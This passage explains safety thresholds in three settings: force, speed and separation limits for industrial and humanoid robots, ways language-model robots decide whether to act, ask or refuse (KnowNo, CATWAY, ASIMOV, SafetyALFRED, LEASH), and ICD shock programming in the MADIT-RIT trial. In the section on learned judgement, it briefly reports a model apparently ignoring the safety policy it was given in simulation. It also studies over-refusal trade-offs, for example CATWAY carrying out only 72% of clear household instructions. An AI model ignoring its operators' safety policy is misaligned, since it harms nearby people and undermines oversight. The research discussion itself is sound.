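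The main international rules are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in workplaces. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added detailed limits for robots that share space with people. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 revision of Part 2 absorbed most of that specification. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that collaboration is a property of the whole application, including the workpiece and the task. The old term encouraged the belief that some arms are safe by design, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, regard as a real risk.

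### Limiting the force of contact

The first method, power and force limiting, lets a robot touch people but caps the force and pressure of the contact. The table lists some of the limits from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same values. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 1 kg.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Force in a brief impact |
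|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No allowance |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 160–210 N/cm² | 420 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 440 N |

A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Pressure is usually the tighter limit for edges and corners. Force matters more for broad or padded surfaces, which can injure deeper tissue or knock someone over without pressing hard on any one spot. DGUV asks integrators to keep people's heads out of the robot's reach.

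The limits are twice as high for brief impacts as for clamping, so whether a contact is allowed can depend on how it is classified. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a critique named after the specification, points out that the specification's definitions conflict. Suppose a robot traps a forearm with 250 N but detects the collision and pulls back at once. One definition treats this as clamping because the arm cannot move away, so the contact exceeds the 160 N limit. Another depends on how long the force lasts, so the same contact counts as a brief impact and is within the 320 N limit.

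The cap has to hold even when the robot's ordinary software fails. DGUV therefore counts a limit on force or speed only if it is a designated safety function built to a set standard of reliability. Programming the robot to move gently does not count. When integrators measure contact forces, they must switch off all other limits or assume the worst case.

### Whose pain the limits reflect

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults. A device pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the body with increasing force until the volunteer began to feel pain. The limits are the third quartile of the results. About three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below them, so contact within the limits may hurt.

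DGUV's research institute derived the force limits from 180 publications, aiming to stay below the mildest grade of injury on a standard medical scale. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) called these limits preliminary and tried to replace them with limits based on measurements. They tested 112 people, 68 men and 44 women, using a plunger for clamping and a swinging pendulum for impacts.

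Behrens and colleagues propose clamping limits of 120 to 160 N for hands, close to the 140 N in ISO/TS 15066. For the shoulder joint they propose 60 N, while the standard allows 210 N. Earlier work had suggested that bruising begins at about three times the force that causes pain, so the existing shoulder limit may not even prevent bruises. Behrens and colleagues retested 11 people with the Mainz plunger, and the Mainz pressure values were on average almost three times theirs. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* likewise found that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, although the most pain people could bear lay above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that results vary considerably with how each study makes contact.

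Sex also affects how much force causes pain at many places on the body. According to the model Behrens and colleagues fitted to their data, a blunt object pressing on the palm with 140 N, the current limit, would hurt about 87% of women and 62% of men. Their proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male.

The volunteers were all between 16 and 67, and doctors excluded anyone whose health might have complicated or biased the tests. Nobody tested the neck muscle, because a blow there might damage nerves, so its proposed limits are estimates based on the temple. These gaps are smaller in a factory than elsewhere. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from the scope of ISO 10218-2. A designer of home robots could not assume that the same forces are safe for a toddler or a frail 85-year-old.

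DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* states that the standards committees have the follow-up test results and will take them into account in the next revision. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard keeps the old values in an annex that is officially only informative, though integrators must measure contact forces and pressures.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot wait until it hits someone to find out how large the force will be, so the integrator has to convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the flesh. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment both masses are moving at the same speed, and the kinetic energy lost so far equals the energy stored in the spring, F²/2k. The highest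 safe speed is therefore

**v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H),**

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the masses of the robot and the body part that take part in the collision.

A forearm has an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, and the force limit for a brief impact on it is 320 N. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kg may therefore move at up to 1.2 m/s.

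If the forearm is trapped against a table, it cannot recoil, and m_H is effectively infinite. With the clamping limit of 160 N, the highest safe speed drops to 0.21 m/s. Zanella and colleagues object that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but does not change m_H. In this example, that would permit 0.6 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a peak force of about 470 N on the trapped arm, well above even the limit for brief impacts.

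The robot's effective mass in a collision is also uncertain. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the full mass of the load. This estimate is often too high, which slows the robot for no benefit, but in some arm positions it is too low and the calculated speed is unsafe.

### Keeping a protective distance

The second method, speed and separation monitoring, aims to stop the robot before anyone reaches it. The robot must stay at least a protective separation distance away from people while it moves. The 2025 standard makes the formula for this distance binding:

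**S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.**

- **v_h** is the person's speed towards the robot. If the system does not measure it, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the default as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
- **T_r** is the reaction time, between detecting the person and starting to brake.
- **T_s** is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- **v_r** is the robot's speed towards the person.
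- **S_s** is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** and **Z_r** are allowances for error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. The person walks 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot moves 0.1 m before it starts braking and 0.15 m while braking, so the total distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 m. If the allowances for intrusion and sensor error added 0.3 m, the robot would have to start reacting when the person was 1.19 m away.

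Most of the 0.89 m comes from the person's movement, so a robot that stops sooner can work much closer to people. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to 0.49 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of 0.236 m for a commercial arm moving at 5 m/s, assuming a reaction time of 0.004 seconds and a braking distance of 0.05 m. But an arm that braked steadily from 5 m/s in the paper's stated stopping time of 0.1 seconds would travel 0.25 m while braking, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m. If its reaction time were also 0.1 seconds, the total would be 1.07 m.

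Many installations slow the robot gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the outer field, and stops when they reach the inner one. The system also records where people stand and proposes new boundaries, comparing them with the old ones on cost, working speed and floor space.

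The robot does not have to predict whether a passer-by will reach for a part, because the formula assumes that anyone nearby may walk straight at it. But the sensor has to detect people, and the formula's default approach speed has to be at least as high as theirs. In the first example, someone running at 3 m/s would need a separation distance of 1.45 m. Force limits protect even people the sensors miss, provided the integrator correctly anticipated which part of the body the robot could hit and with what.

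### Robots that fall when they lose power

Both methods work best when stopping is safe. A fixed arm can brake and hold its position, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay balanced, and cutting that power may drop the robot onto someone. Like the Cruise vehicle's movement after a collision, this fallback can itself hurt people.

A falling robot can release far more energy than the contact in the forearm example, where the flesh may absorb only about 1.3 joules before the force reaches 320 N. If a 60 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, it releases about 470 joules, more than 350 times as much, though only part of that would go into a person it hit. People would also need to stay farther away. A robot 1.7 m tall can land on anyone within about that distance, and if it takes a second to fall, a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 m, so the clear radius would have to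 be about 3.3 m.

Existing standards leave a gap for mobile robots that must balance, according to a proposal for a new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, still well short of publication. A separate Part 2 would cover how companies install such robots.

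ISO's public summary mentions the danger of a robot becoming unstable without power but does not prescribe a fallback. One option is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or kneels before its power goes off. Another is to stand still under power until the area is clear. Both are better than an immediate fall, but only if the balance system works, and that may be the part that failed. If an arm is out of control, taking two seconds to kneel also leaves two more seconds in which the arm could hit someone. A better design would let the robot cut power to its arms while its legs kept it upright, although limp arms could still upset its balance.

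A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company developing humanoid robots for factories and homes, has drawn attention to the missing rules. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his allegations that the robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Gruendel also says the company "gutted" a safety plan after he presented it to investors. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls the allegations false.

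No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported as of early December 2026, so they remain unproven. A verdict might settle only why Figure dismissed him. Finding out whether the robots can exceed a given force requires measurement, and the refrigerator allegation, if true, would show why the measurements have to cover malfunctions.

### Knives, hot liquids and lost time

Force limits restrict how hard a robot pushes, but a robot can also hurt someone in other ways. It can spill a pan of boiling water over a person without touching them. A knife is dangerous at forces far below the limits for a blunt surface. If its edge touches a forearm over an area of 0.01 cm², a force of 1.8 N, about the weight of a mobile phone, reaches the pressure limit of 180 N/cm². ISO/TS 15066 allows no sharp shapes on the robot's surface, and ISO 10218-2 excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids.

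These exclusions suit a factory, where an integrator knows in advance what the robot will carry. A general-purpose robot in a kitchen might pick up a sponge and then a knife. It would need a different limit for each and would have to recognise which one it was holding. Safety would then depend again on the robot's confidence in its own judgement, a dependence the force cap was meant to reduce. A force limit also doesn't help the robot judge the consequences of following an instruction, such as one to hand the knife to a child.

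Strict limits also make robots slow. At the 0.21 m/s calculated for a trapped forearm, an arm takes 3.9 seconds to move 0.8 m, compared with 0.7 seconds at 1.2 m/s. Over 3,000 such movements, the difference adds up to about 2.7 hours. Behrens and colleagues question whether preventing pain justifies the lost output, and suggest that the field discuss limits closer to the onset of injury. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so tripling the force limit would triple the permitted speed.

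Higher limits are easiest to justify where a slow robot would leave people doing heavy or repetitive work that injures them anyway. But workers would be bruised for extra output that mostly benefits their employer. The volunteers in the clamping tests could also stop the plunger as soon as it hurt, while a worker with a trapped hand may be unable to stop the robot. Higher limits are therefore easier to defend for brief knocks to the arms and legs than for clamping.

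Integrators can avoid some of this conflict by combining the two methods, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explores. The robot can run fast when nobody is near and slow to a force-limited speed as someone approaches. This recovers much of the lost time, but if the scanner misses a worker, the arm would still be moving at full speed when they reached it.

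## Robots run by language models that act, ask or refuse

Many robots now use a language model to turn instructions in ordinary language into actions. Such a robot can stay within every force limit and still carry out a harmful instruction, such as one to put a metal bowl in a microwave. It needs a rule for when to follow an instruction, when to ask a question and when to refuse.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 uses two models, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A reasoning model uses the instruction and camera images to break the task into steps, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into motor commands. The reasoning model also uses live video to check whether a step has worked before it starts the next one, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

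A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole plan, which measures how likely the model was to write those words, not whether the action is safe. This probability tends to fall as the plan gets longer, so "put the bowl in the microwave" can score higher than the safer "put the plastic bowl in the microwave".

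### Asking when more than one option remains

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoided the length problem with KnowNo, a system that turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each letter.

These probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, so KnowNo corrects for that with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off using past cases:

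1. People collect example tasks, 400 in KnowNo's case, and label the correct option in each.
2. The program records how much confidence the model gave to each correct option.
3. The designer chooses a target success rate, say 85%. The program finds the confidence level that the correct option reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples.
4. In a new task, the program keeps every option at or above that level. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

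Suppose the cut-off is 20%, and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If it gives them 90% and 5%, only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off, so the robot picks it up without asking.

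The method guarantees that the robot will succeed in at least 85% of new tasks, provided they come from the same mix as the examples. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the plans still met the target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the model they mainly used.

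The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the model has an accurate description of the scene, and that the robot can physically carry out the plan. The last assumption failed in tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%. In another test, a robot arm sorting toy food asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A fleet that asked this often could overwhelm its human helpers, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

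For safety, the target's main weakness is that it counts all failures equally. A robot that fails in 15% of tasks meets the target whether it brings the wrong drink or starts a fire. The designer could require 99% success, but the robot would then ask many more questions even in low-risk tasks such as fetching a drink.

### Giving each mistake its own cost

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, instead assigns a cost to each kind of mistake. CATWAY is a program that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assumes that every instruction is in one of four conditions, which the robot cannot observe directly:

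- **Clear:** the robot can carry it out, the rules permit it, and it has only one reasonable meaning.
- **Ambiguous:** it has several meanings that call for different actions, such as "put a bolt in tray 1" where there are three types of bolt.
- **Infeasible:** the robot lacks the object, location or ability it needs.
- **Unsafe:** it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it.

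The table, called a loss matrix, shows the cost of each action in each condition.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that asks about an unsafe instruction receives a penalty of 2, because the person may insist and the robot may then obey. Derner presents the penalties as preferences rather than measurements, and an operator can change them.

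The program chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it has ruled out ambiguous and infeasible, and let p be the probability that the instruction is clear. Executing then has an expected cost of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected cost of p + 2(1 − p). Executing is better when

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to **p > 18/19**, or about 94.7%. Refusing costs 4p, which is lower than the cost of asking when p is below 40%. The robot should therefore refuse below 40%, ask between 40% and 94.7%, and execute above that. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot can execute at 83%, because the mistake costs less. Raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 would raise the 94.7% threshold to about 99%, but would leave the threshold for refusing at 40%.

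To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to identify which condition an instruction is in, and once to rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. A statistical formula, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines the outputs. Derner then tested CATWAY, without refitting the formula, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation tasks by other researchers. He tested six versions, using three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

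The table gives the average cost per instruction, where lower is better. The last column counts unsafe instructions executed at the first decision, out of 852 (142 instructions for each of six versions).

| Method | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV | Unsafe executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 4 |
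| Plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Three yes/no questions in a fixed order | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 5 |

CATWAY refused 849 of the 852 unsafe instructions immediately and asked about the other three, which it did not execute even after a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The plain prompt executed only one unsafe instruction. Even if that was a household instruction, it added less than 0.01 to the plain prompt's average penalty of 0.83, so almost all of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding milder mistakes. CATWAY also asked more questions and carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

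Conformal prediction also performed well, and outside the household set its results did not differ significantly from CATWAY's. The benefit of explicit costs is therefore clearest on instructions like those used to fit the formula. Explicit costs also let an operator change priorities without collecting new examples.

The test involved only text. Derner drafted many of the instructions with an AI model from the same family as one of the models he tested. He also saw test results before he defined the 120 candidate designs and the rule for choosing among them, though the rule used only the fitting data.

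### Ten identical answers can still be wrong

CATWAY asks a model the same question ten times, and its results show why consistency is weak evidence that a model is right. One of the six versions, Gemma 4 without reasoning, gave the same answer all ten times for 98% of the instructions used to fit the formula. In the household test, it called 199 instructions clear all ten times, and 38 of those answers (19%) were wrong according to the labels. With the factory arm and the delivery robot, it called 42 instructions clear all ten times and was right about all of them.

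A simpler version of CATWAY that used only the ten answers had learned from the household examples to treat a unanimous "clear" as unreliable, so it asked unnecessary questions about all 42 of those instructions. The full version avoided this because it also used the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, which still varied when the ten answers were unanimous.

Gaus and colleagues, whose simulated robot was safer waiting than driving straight on, also studied when uncertainty scores help. In one test, they removed half the frames from videos of people's activities. Letting the software act only when its uncertainty was low reduced its error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. On a harder dataset, where the software was right only 46% of the time even with complete videos, the same approach made no difference. The scores were little better than chance at detecting activities the software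 had not been trained to recognise. This is a serious gap for a home robot, which will often meet things that were not in its training data.

They also calculated how the best cut-off changes as errors become worse relative to deferrals. Under the earlier rule for asking, a robot whose errors are 20 times as bad as a deferral should defer once the chance of an error exceeds 5%. Their software used an uncertainty score from 0 to 1 instead of a probability of error. When errors counted for little, the best cut-off was 1.0, which means always acting. It fell to 0.236 when an error was 20 times as bad as a deferral.

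### Several kinds of confidence at once

A robot that responds to speech can understand the words perfectly and still be wrong to act. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, list three conditions for a voice assistant: the speaker was talking to it, the speaker had the authority to give the command, and it heard the words correctly. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

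0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A system that checks only its confidence in the words would use 95%. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which an audio model chose the right tool for a command at least 96% of the time. When a different person gave the same command and the model should have stayed silent, it did so in only 1% of cases.

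Whether 86% is enough depends on the action. In their example, a correct action gains 1, a question costs 0.3, and asking always settles the matter. If a wrong action costs C, the assistant should act without asking when its confidence is at least

**1 − 0.3/(1 + C).**

For a reversible action with C = 1, such as reading out the weather, the threshold is 85%, so 86% is just enough. For an irreversible action with C = 10, such as placing an order, the threshold is about 97%, and each of the three conditions would have to be about 99% likely. On recorded speech, the assistant acted on 41% of other people's conversation without an explicit decision step and on 7% to 10% with one. With that step, it still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, provided its questions were answered successfully.

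A robot also has to identify the right object and grasp it properly. If success depends on five independent conditions, each met 95% of the time, the robot succeeds 77% of the time. A plan with ten steps that are each 95% reliable succeeds only 60% of the time. KnowNo sets its cut-off from the model's least confident correct step in each example plan, so that the target success rate applies to the whole plan.

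### Actions barred at any confidence

Some designers take certain decisions away from the model altogether. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) proposes a system in which language models diagnose and repair faults at charging stations. The system makes a repair itself if its confidence is at least 85%, but also notifies an operator if its confidence is between 85% and 90%. Between 70% and 85%, it recommends a repair and waits for approval. Below 70%, it passes the problem to a person.

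These levels do not apply to actions involving high-voltage contactors (the heavy switches that connect the power), grid protection relays, emergency stops, safety-related firmware or access control systems. The system may never take these actions by itself, however confident it is, but a person still can.

The threshold formula suggests one reason for such a ban. Suppose that wrongly switching on a high-voltage contactor is 10,000 times as bad as needlessly waiting for a technician. The system should then act only if it is more than 99.99% sure, which allows an error rate of at most 0.01%. Cherifi fitted the confidence score to 2,000 labelled cases. Even if the system had made no mistakes in any of them, that would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.15%, or 15 times the limit. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 cases without a mistake.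 Until someone collects them, a ban is preferable because a 99.99% threshold would imply more precision than the data support.

But a ban has to specify the action precisely. Closing a contactor turns on the power, while opening one cuts it, which may be the safest response to a fire. Cherifi's list covers any action that affects a contactor, though the design also includes a separate small model in the charger that can take immediate protective action. Cherifi works for the consultancy that developed and tested the system. The test used a prepared set of incidents, so the system's performance at real charging stations is unknown.

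### Recognising a hazard and dealing with it

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) distinguishes physical limits, such as those on force and speed, from "semantic action safety", which covers the common sense a robot needs in places that weren't set up for robots. Google DeepMind tests the latter with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether a model can judge the risk of injury, recognise danger developing in a video and respect the limits of a particular robot's body. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and had difficulty keeping to the robot's limits. Smaller models and those given less computing time usually did worse, which is a problem because robots often have to decide quickly.

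A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests what the reasoning model does when it controls a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop in an emergency, withhold tasks the action model cannot do, and ask for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Hansen and Xu report that their new reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear.

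Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks do not measure the whole delay between a hazard and a real robot's response. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres while a model takes half a second to decide, so a correct decision can still come too late.

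A model that can identify a hazard may still fail to act on it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated kitchens. In one example, a robot has to wash a butter knife, but a phone is in the sink. The researchers asked one copy of the model whether the scene contained a hazard. They gave another copy the washing task and checked whether it removed the phone first.

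The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 92.5% of hazards but dealt with only 60.1%, even with an accurate written description of the scene. With camera images alone, it identified 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. The table shows its results with the written description.

| Hazard | Identified | Dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 100% |
| Appliance misuse | 100% | 93% |
| Food spoilage | 100% | 92% |
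| Property damage | 86% | 36% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 93% | 29% |
| Falls and trips | 76% | 12% |

Both copies had the same description, so a failure to see the hazard does not fully explain the gap. The robot's task is also harder, because the question draws attention to safety, while the robot has to combine safety with another job and choose the right action at the right moment. Splitting the work between a model that looks for hazards and one that deals with them helped only slightly.

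In some cases, a model dealt with more hazards than it identified. With images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified half of the food spoilage hazards but dealt with all of them, perhaps because the safe action was already a normal part of the task. A questionnaire can therefore underestimate a robot's safety as well as overestimate it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested this model on only 100 examples, and there are now much stronger models.

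*LEASH* (2026) tested some of these newer models with an added safety layer. In simulation, the layer cut the harm rate of robots run by GPT-6 Astra from 11.2% to zero, and the model's success rate rose slightly. On a real robot, four leading models caused no observed harm in 13 runs each, but 13 runs are too few to rule out a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

Good judgement was not enough to keep the weaker models from causing harm. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna planned routes that kept a drink away from a laptop, but it also knocked things over and collided with people. Even with the safety layer, it caused harm in 12.7% of runs. Some of that harm came from unstable movement, which better reasoning about hazards would not prevent.

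### Learned judgement or fixed rules

Supporters of learned judgement argue that nobody can write a rule for every hazard in a home. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the common-sense limits on a robot's behaviour as "innumerable". For example, few engineers would think to write a rule covering GPT-6 Luna's route around the laptop.

People who prefer fixed rules can reply that a model may not follow what it has learned, or even what someone tells it. In some of the *LEASH* simulations, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy it was given. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, adds that a benchmark tests a model under set conditions but does not establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. A factory might allow a robot to carry a blade in one room but not in the next.

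*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) proposes having a model write safety rules in plain language, based on examples of undesirable situations. People can read and correct these rules much more easily than a model's internal judgement. However, the robot still relies on a model to decide when a rule applies.

Derner's results partly support both sides. Asking three yes/no questions in a fixed order led to more unsafe actions than any other method in the table, so a rigid procedure is not automatically safer. But when CATWAY had an extra rule that barred execution above a set level of estimated risk, it also executed no unsafe instructions. The rule added at most 0.004 to the average cost, so a firm limit need not make a robot much less useful.

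Fixed rules work best when the software can identify a forbidden action from the command itself. A charging station's software can tell that a command would operate a high-voltage contactor, so it can block the command no matter how confident the model is. A household robot told never to hand a knife to a child has to recognise both the knife and the child to apply the rule. If it mistakes the child for a short adult, it can break the rule without its software detecting a violation.

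## Heart implants and how their shock thresholds were tested

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device, usually with a wire into the heart, that monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerous rhythms with no doctor involved. Unlike a household robot, it can't ask a question before it acts, because the patient may be seconds from losing consciousness. It can kill by missing a dangerous rhythm, which may leave the heart pumping no blood, or by giving a needless treatment, which occasionally sets off a dangerous rhythm in a heart that was safe. Doctors have compared different ICD thresholds in a randomised trial, evidence that the road and factory cases lack.

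### How the implant decides

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient dies within minutes unless the rhythm is restored. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast but more orderly rhythm from the same chambers. It may turn into fibrillation, make the patient faint, or stop by itself. Fast rhythms can also start higher in the heart, as in atrial fibrillation or hard exercise, and these rarely need a shock.

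The ICD times each heartbeat and checks whether the rate stays above a programmed cut-off for a programmed time. At the slower rates it treats, it may then look for signs that the rhythm began above the heart's lower chambers, such as a gradual start or a normally shaped electrical signal. If it finds none, it can pace the heart with a burst of small, usually painless pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm. If that fails, it charges for a few seconds and delivers a shock.

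The rates of harmless and dangerous heart rhythms overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Wilkoff explains in *Consensus Statement on Optimal ICD Programming and Testing* why doctors long preferred the devices to treat quickly. The first patients had all survived a cardiac arrest, and doctors feared that the device would miss fibrillation or that a late shock would fail. Early ICDs also stored no recordings, so nobody could see how often they fired needlessly. Until recently, typical factory settings started treatment after about 2.8 to 5 seconds.

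### The MADIT-RIT trial

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested those settings in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three programs and followed them for 1.4 years on average. All the patients had an ICD for primary prevention, meaning they were at high risk but had no history of a sustained dangerous rhythm. The delays in the table begin after the device has detected a run of fast beats.

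| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| 170–199 beats per minute | Treat after 2.5 s | Do not treat | Treat after 60 s |
| 200–249 beats per minute | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 12 s |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 2.5 s |
| Patients with a false alarm | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
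| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Cardiologists call a false alarm "inappropriate therapy", meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not need it. Most false alarms were pacing. Fainting, the most obvious nonfatal sign of a miss, was not significantly more common in either new group.

A hazard ratio of 0.45 means that patients in the high-rate group died at 45% of the rate in the conventional group. The confidence interval is wide, compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 15% to 76%. The delayed group's interval just includes no effect. The trial's main outcome was false alarms, and the finding about mortality depends on a difference of 18 deaths.

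Experts disagreed about how strong the trial's evidence was. Moss called the findings "very strong" in CardioExchange's *A New Era in ICD Therapy* (2012), which also notes that the ICD maker Boston Scientific funded the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) described the results as hypothesis-generating and in need of further study.

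### Why treating less may have saved lives

The high-rate program also treated real ventricular rhythms in fewer patients, 9% compared with 22% in the conventional group. For every 100 patients, the higher threshold therefore spared 16 people a false alarm and left about 13 without treatment for a real ventricular rhythm. Fewer people died in the high-rate group, although the higher threshold would look far worse than the conventional one if each of those 13 counted as a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

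Doctors had been overestimating M, the harm that treatment prevents. The conventional ICDs had often classified the rhythm correctly but treated episodes that would have stopped on their own. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes an earlier trial in which 34% of fast episodes in the group assigned to shocks ended while the device was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds.

This explains why waiting did little harm. Waiting may also have saved lives, possibly because the treatments themselves are dangerous. Shocks can injure heart muscle, and pacing can speed up a rhythm it is meant to stop. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, found that patients had 2.6 times the risk of death after an inappropriate treatment and 6.3 times the risk after an appropriate shock. Patients who received only appropriate pacing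 had no detectable increase, although the confidence interval ran from about a third of the risk to almost three times the risk.

Sicker hearts also trigger more treatments, so these associations may partly reflect the illness. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a study in which repeated shocks caused by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. If the shocks alone were responsible, those caused by a faulty wire should have had a similar effect.

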